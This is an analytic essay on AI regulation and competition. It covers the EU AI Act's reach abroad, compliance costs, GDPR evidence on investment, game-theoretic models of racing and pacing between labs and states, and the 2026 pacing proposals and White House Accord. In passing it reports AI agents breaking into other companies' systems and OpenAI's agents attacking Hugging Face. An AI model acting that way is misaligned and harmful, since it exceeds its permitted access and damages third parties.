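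*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times, argues the opposite. It notes that companies must comply to sell in the EU, that the act applies to companies abroad, and that its fines are larger than those in most European technology laws. Those are good reasons for a company to obey the act in Europe, but they don't explain why it would obey elsewhere. For that, the article relies on the cost of running separate systems for separate markets, though it also notes that American companies have responded to other recent European laws by redesigning only their European services. Its main new evidence is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis, so the claimed revival rests on about 96 foreign companies that mention the act.

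*Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence? (2025)* falls between these two, finding the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. The split between applications and general-purpose models may explain why. There is hardly any sign yet that the act has changed hiring or credit software outside Europe. Most leading developers of frontier models have accepted European duties that cover models they sell everywhere, but many of those duties resemble what they were already doing.

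CEPA acknowledged that a scandal might still lead governments to adopt the EU's text because it was ready to use. Such a scandal occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems. So far, Congress has responded with its own proposals. The EU has been seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which it would need less if its law were spreading unaided.

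One of Brookings' forecasts can already be tested. Brookings expected companies to add the notice that a chatbot is an AI to their websites everywhere, since a separate European version would hardly be worth the trouble. It thought they might not do the same for phone apps, which often differ by country. The European requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. A researcher could open the same few hundred chatbots from Paris, São Paulo and Chicago, compare what they display, and check archived copies from before August to see which notices were new.

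## Whether regulating first costs a country capability

If one country passes a strict AI law and no others follow, it alone bears the disadvantages. People who say the race must be won fear that it would lose its lead. A rule can set a country back in three ways: companies spend money on complying, they finish or release products later, or they and their investors go elsewhere. These affect a company with billions in revenue differently from one with ten employees, so a study of startups can be a poor guide to how a rule affects frontier companies.

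### Compliance bills and delays

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is €31 billion over five years. Mueller announced it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and predicted that the act would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The total apparently comes from applying a compliance cost of 17 percent to all spending on AI. CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had calculated the 17 percent with two partners for the European Commission, which proposed the act. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that its figure applies in full only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only to companies that had met none of the requirements beforehand. Limiting the cost to high-risk systems is enough to reduce the estimate to about €3 billion.

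Compliance can still be expensive for a small company with a high-risk product. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to document and check its work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. A startup with €1 million in the bank would spend about a fifth to a third of it on the setup. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which is critical of the act, puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites the older figures of up to 17 percent and up to €400,000.

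Compliance costs are small for a frontier developer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated from a draft of the law that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model, or at most €13.4 million for a model that costs €1 billion. The Future Society favors stricter rules, so it had an incentive to estimate low. But Miles Brundage, who criticized parts of the EU's draft code for such models, also thought big companies could mostly meet the code's most demanding requirements (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

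Computing power is harder to replace than money. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. If a law required this for all work, a company whose chips were already fully in use would have to switch a sixth of them to monitoring.

Delay could also hurt a frontier developer, but only if the rule holds up research and not just sales. The late European launches that GovAI counted held up only sales, and developers could still train their next models in the meantime. But if only one country required developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, that country would lose part of its lead.

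Developers can also face interruptions in a country without a comprehensive AI law. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes how American export controls led Anthropic to cut off public access to its Fable model in 2026. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to suspend access for everyone to be sure of complying.

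In a survey by The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, nearly 60 percent of European firms said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American firms. That gap is smaller than one would expect from the headlines. Jones (2025) adds in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features. The association lobbies for lighter rules, and the survey recorded its members' own impressions.

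### What the GDPR did to investment

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can measure their effects. The GDPR is the best substitute because it was strict, came before most comparable laws, and took effect on a known date, May 25, 2018.

Most economists who study the effects of the GDPR, Europe's data privacy law, use difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in a place without the law from the change in Europe, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without it. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for European and American technology startups between July 2017 and September 2018. Relative to the American trend, European startups closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week after the law took effect, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less.

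The published version of the study used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found that monthly deals fell 26.1 percent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 percent for startups that relied heavily on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. The larger fall among data-reliant startups points to the privacy law, since a general European slump would have been less likely to hit them harder than other companies. The effect was largest in the first six months. Wagman had support from an outside organization, Data Catalyst, but later work on other outcomes also tends to find harm.

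The design exaggerates the damage to Europe's economy because money moves between the two groups. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and investors shift ten of them from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals, but with 90 deals to America's 110, it has fallen 18 percent relative to America. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson 2023), a review of the field, discusses this problem. It hardly matters to someone worried about a race, because the relative figure is what counts in a race.

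The later studies suggest that American investors pulled back most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that European deals led by Americans fell by 20.63 percent, while deals by European investors fell by a statistically insignificant 12.98 percent. Some Americans stayed but let a European partner lead. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. This design is better because a shock that hit all European industries equally would cancel out.

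### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. The German state of Baden-Württemberg paid for part of the work.

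Janßen and colleagues compared app exits before and after the GDPR because the law covers any app with European users, which left few apps anywhere to serve as a control. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the law applied, and the total in Apple's store did not drop similarly. The Oxford researchers conclude that Google itself removed many of the apps whose exit Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR.

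The objection is strong for the apps that left, which few people used, but weaker for the apps that were never launched. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the number of all new apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Still, both stores were about a decade old, and a maturing market might have attracted fewer newcomers even without any law.

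Other studies agree that smaller and younger companies suffered more. Johnson's review finds mostly harm to firms but mixed evidence on innovation. It also reports that in the law's second year, European firms on Microsoft's cloud stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than expected from a comparison with American firms. The law was intended to cause part of this reduction. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper in which the drug companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18 percent fewer mid-stage clinical trials, an effect that was "immediate and persistent".

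### Whether strict rules can spur innovation

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed regulation makes companies innovate. In the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, a rule leads to some new inventions, while the strong version adds that these are worth more than the cost of compliance, so the regulated companies get ahead of their foreign rivals. Regulating AI first would help a country in a race only if the strong version were true.

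Tests have given more support to the weak version. Jia, Jin and Wagman cite a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer, which found little connection between an industry's compliance costs and its patent applications. After the GDPR, investment in European startups working on privacy and security rose by 50 percent while investment in European startups overall fell by 36 percent, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. The law created a market for privacy tools, but that market did not make up for the investment that other startups lost.

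Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, are more optimistic. They compared European and American patent applications before and after three sets of EU rules. After the GDPR, applications for privacy patents grew by 22.6 percent in Europe and 47.4 percent in America. Among those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, growth was 70.9 percent in Europe and 44.2 percent in America. They treat this kind of international participation as a measure of quality, though it also measures how international the teams were. AI patent applications grew faster in Europe than in America after the AI Act, but the "after" period was only 2021, when the act was still a draft. The EU was also subsidizing chips and research. In a stricter comparison with a weighted mix of other countries, they found no effect of either law distinguishable from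 chance.

AI rules might well produce better safety tests, monitoring tools and protection against theft. Companies could sell these inventions abroad, but the inventions alone would not give a country the most capable models.

### Why Europe has so few frontier models

Europe's best-known developer is France's Mistral, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States and China. The AI Act is too recent to have caused this. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the act, and GPT-4 in March 2023, a year before the European Parliament approved it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

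Investors can react to a law before it applies, so the AI Act could have affected investment before it took effect. But the 2021 draft dealt mainly with uses of AI such as hiring software, and *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, finds that companies with a larger European presence and faster AI hiring earned higher stock returns when the Commission announced it. Investors apparently expected experience with EU rules to be an advantage. Because the study compares companies with one another, it can't show whether the industry as a whole gained, and an advantage for experienced companies may put new ones at a disadvantage.

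Money explains Europe's lag behind the United States better than regulation does. Jia and colleagues report that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013 the EU has had 11 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the United States has had 137. This gap matters especially for AI, which receives nearly half of the world's venture funding, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty* reports that the United States also controls about three quarters of the computing power for frontier AI. Electricity for new data centers is also expensive in Europe.

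Tomić and Dragičević estimated what explains a broader gap between the EU and the United States, in research spending as a share of GDP, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Fragmented capital markets explained 51 percent of the gap, the mix of industries 48 percent, and public research spending 34 percent. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent. Regulation explained 1.7 percent, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap widened steadily from 0.82 to 1.40 percentage points, and it did not widen faster when the EU adopted any of the three sets of rules. However, their measure of regulation is a general index of how strictly countries regulate markets, which may miss the effect of data and AI laws.

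They also dispute that Europe is losing its AI researchers. In 2022, European organizations applied for about 98 AI patents with American inventors, while American organizations applied for about 77 with European inventors. But the records classify inventors by where they live. A French researcher who has moved to San Francisco counts as American, so the comparison misses researchers who have left Europe.

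Some of these causes are partly regulatory. A startup that must satisfy different authorities in Paris, Warsaw and Rome faces a market divided by rules, and a single European law could make that better or worse. Japan and Canada provide a rough check on whether AI rules explain Europe's lag, since both have looser rules and neither has a leading developer.

### China and California

Early binding rules don't have to destroy a country's AI developers. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier since. The rules apply mainly to public services, so companies can still train and test models in-house, and the state heavily supports its chip industry. Chinese developers might be even closer to the frontier without the rules, but the constraint they complain about is limited computing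 power.

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has regulated frontier developers under SB 53 since January 2026. None of the three has left, and Anthropic raised $65 billion a few months after the law took effect, so investors were evidently not alarmed. But SB 53 mostly requires documents that the leading companies already produced, and those companies settled in California long before the law existed. California is good evidence that a state can pass a light law without losing much capability. The effect of a strict law there remains untested because Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

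### The companies that never start

The best argument that early rules hinder innovation is that they reduce the number of new companies. Fixed costs and legal uncertainty hurt new firms most, and investors avoid those firms first. If nobody can tell in advance which startups will succeed, a country with fewer startups will also lose some that would have succeeded. The newsletter Silicon Continent cites a count of around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators, so a small company may face many rules that it could afford to follow individually but not together. Successful founders may also leave. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, reports that 40 of the 147 EU startups that reached a value of $1 billion moved abroad, mostly to the United States, though they may have moved for capital or customers rather than because of regulation.

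Suppose a country has 1,000 AI startups and each has a one in 500 chance of becoming a frontier developer. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If 26 percent of them never get funding, which is about how much deals fell after the GDPR, the chance drops to 77 percent. That loss is real, but it is much smaller than the loss of startups and would take years to show. It gives little support to the claim that testing today's largest models would make a country lose a lead measured in months.

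However, a startup can become a major AI developer within a few years, as Anthropic has since 2021. A law can spare startups by setting a threshold, as SB 53 does by reserving its strictest duties for developers with large revenues. The EU's high-risk duties depend mainly on what a product does, so even a ten-person firm that makes hiring software will have to meet them.

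## When rivals would agree to slow down

A rule that would lose a country its lead if it acted alone sets it back much less if its rivals slow down too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why two firms that would both prefer to stop might not.

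### When stopping pays

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology further also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm that is level with its rival gains by continuing as long as

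proportional gain in profit from advancing > hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent. Continuing for that month raises the expected value of those profits by about 1 percent if the chance of losing everything is 2 percent, but lowers it by about 1 percent if the chance is 4 percent.

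When the hazard is low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the hazard is high, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. The firms then face a coordination problem, as in the stag hunt. Competition delays the point at which a firm becomes willing to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, advancing raises the value of the market at a rate of 30 percent per unit of technology, and a firm that is level with its rival gains another 50 percent by taking market share. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent and rises as the technology advances. The firms may continue until they reach 3.5 units, whereas they would stop at 1.0 if neither could take market share from the other.

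If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the inequality fails. If one firm stopped there, the other would stop too, because getting further ahead of a stopped rival would not be worth the risk. Each firm knows this, so either can stop first and be confident that the other will follow.

This conclusion depends on the risk ending when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the danger from growing. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh replace the hazard rate in the inequality with its rate of increase, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and the hazard rate rises by one percentage point per unit of technology. At a hazard rate of 5 percent, a firm continues only if the gain in profit is above 10 percent. At 15 percent, a gain above 5 percent is enough,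 because the firm has less of a future to protect. Firms might therefore race for longer in a world that already had dangerous AI.

### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

AI companies can't watch each other's training runs, so in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to disaster. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together can be one too. In their main numerical example, each firm gets 10 if both stop at once, 1.2 if both race forever, and 0.7 if it stops but its rival never does. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium in that example when the average delay exceeds 15 periods.

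They then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. Two rational firms could still stop on an agreed date, or one could stop first and expect the other to follow once it noticed. The table applies their formulas to the same example and shows how confident each firm must be that its rival is rational.

| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
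|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 7% | 30% |
| 1.25 periods | 11% | 13% |
| 0.5 periods | 18% | 8% |

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to continue past the date until it confirms that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting when detection is fast. If both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

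Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. If each firm thinks there is a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can stop on an agreed date when the average monitoring delay is 4 periods. When the delay is 1.25 periods, neither an agreed date nor stopping first works, and they race until disaster. When it is 0.5 periods, a firm does better to stop first than to race forever, though each may still hold out for a while, hoping the other will stop first. If the odds of rationality are twice the threshold, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most one quarter.

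In this example, the required trust is low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. With a less dangerous technology, firms would need far more trust. Half-measures may fail, since inspections good enough to persuade a company to wait and see may still be too slow to make it stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, and disaster can happen only when the most capable system is ahead of it. Firms can race at a speed of 1 or pace themselves at g. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. The outcome depends on where the hazard of racing lies relative to two thresholds:

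(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The first threshold is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down, and the second is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Below the first threshold, lasting restraint is impossible. Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the second, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms don't have to slow down as much.

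In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up, while the leader at some point holds back and waits for it. A leader that wants to keep its position will therefore find this kind of pacing unattractive, even if it worries about disaster.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. If rivals see a new model only at release, a company can race in secret and gain a lead before anyone responds. With the first set of values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75 whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is sustainable only if models stay hidden for no more than 0.27 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators stationed inside companies could shorten this delay. They have in mind organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

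### Restraint by one company or by all

A company that cannot get its rivals to agree might still slow down alone. Gan uses a model of three competing laboratories to estimate how much that would achieve. The model covers a critical period, from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI systems more capable.

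| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | varies by laboratory | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one laboratory reduces risk by only 27 percent as much as the same restraint by all three, or 30 percent if it cuts its share to 10 percent instead. The other laboratories have little reason to slow down as much, because each counts only its own third of the danger and a month's delay would hurt its chance of winning the market. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, of which 7.5 are due to the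 contest for the market. Under a common rule, 0.25 points is enough.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that real companies would race that fast. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. The 69-month figure also requires laboratories to nearly halt capability research, which is much more than most supporters of pacing ask for. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what a government might adopt.

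Restraint by one company could make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three laboratories leads the others to slow down if the market prize is more than three times what each laboratory keeps if it doesn't win, and to speed up if the prize is smaller. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. Such a device has to bind the company that uses it. Anthropic's old promise to pause was a weak one because the company could revise it and did so.

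### When a moratorium suits a government

Governments may care about survival and security more than profit. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both states lose C. A state that pauses has no chance of causing a catastrophe but is less likely to win.

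The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and shows how large C must be before pausing is the better choice.

| Circumstances | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |

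In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. A government that expects to gain little from sprinting, or to suffer little harm from losing, has reason to pause at a much lower C.

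A state that leads the race may choose differently from one that trails. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a victory is good. Under the other assumptions of the first row, the leader pauses even if its rival races, but the follower races even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. If the United States has a comfortable lead, persuading it to pause may therefore be easier than persuading China.

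Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but the term is misleading. If two states both pause, one still wins the full prize safely, which describes careful development better than a ban. The 15 percent risk is an assumption drawn loosely from surveys of AI researchers. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

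They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. Their evidence includes the 2023 Bletchley summit, new government safety institutes and Biden's executive order. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked the order. Public concern may last longer. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

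### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 1,386 people signed it. The request fits the theory, since a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have done the same.

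Amodei's essay followed in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

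He proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check how models were trained as well as how the finished models behaved. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

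Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also make pacing harder to sustain, because companies would know less about what their rivals had built.

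Trump refused because, he said, whoever wins AI wins. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues, he thinks the loser gets almost nothing, which is the belief that most favors racing. Beijing rejected the plan for different reasons. Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against copying American models, and *Global Times* accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance. China had little reason to welcome a plan that left it out of the first two steps and would keep it behind.

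On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on speed.

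Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. It could still reduce the danger if the audits led companies to do more safety work. But in Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. If they also follow a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4 percent. Outside auditors could also help companies trust one another, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

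In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation. His November plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Such a law would bind all American developers at once, which no company can do by restraining itself. But each wait would be short, and it would take at least four such waits to gain even one of the extra years he hoped for in September.

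### Objections to pacing

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites similar warnings from the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who rarely agree about technology companies. The concern is reasonable because if the leading companies agreed to slow down, they could spend less on research without losing their positions, and new competitors might struggle to pay for evaluators and risk assessments. Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

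Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small developers from the strictest duties, as California does. They can also make only the most capable models wait, so that competitors catch up in the meantime, as followers do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The leaders would then lose part of their advantage. Gan suggests that competition authorities distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Critics would have good reason to be suspicious of a company that supported waiting periods but opposed any rule that helped smaller rivals.

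The second objection is that China would gain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A 90-day wait would then use up less of the lead than the 93-day gap between the best open and closed models suggests. But a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months because it could rely on its own research.

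The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone and weaker against short waits. Gan also finds that some domestic rules can make the leading country's own development safer but raise the risk for the world. This happens when they slow the leader late in the critical period, because the follower can then catch up when AI is most dangerous. A government that wanted to use its lead for safety would do better to spread the delay over the whole period. Limiting the follower's access to the leader's discoveries would also gain time but could make an agreement with China less likely.

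The third objection is that nobody could verify an agreement with China. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei accepts this would be difficult. Supporters reply that large training runs need chips and data centers, which inspectors can count and visit. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their computing power, train only in audited data centers and pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors could miss some violations at first, as long as they found a secret project early enough for the other country to respond before it fell permanently behind.

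Gan finds that countries have less time to respond to a secret project the longer a pause lasts. Both countries keep adding computing power, so with every month such a project could reach and pass the old frontier faster. Countries then need more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than they gain from cooperating. In his main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to more safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. All of these durations are well short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan.

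These dates depend on assumed payoffs, and they may be optimistic. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspectors in a data center might also learn things that help their own country in a conflict. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that this risk is why arms control agreements are rare. But the deadline in Gan's model exists because computing power keeps growing. A treaty that also limited the number of new chips would slow that growth and give each country longer to respond. Inspectors can also count new chips more easily than they can judge what a training run is for.
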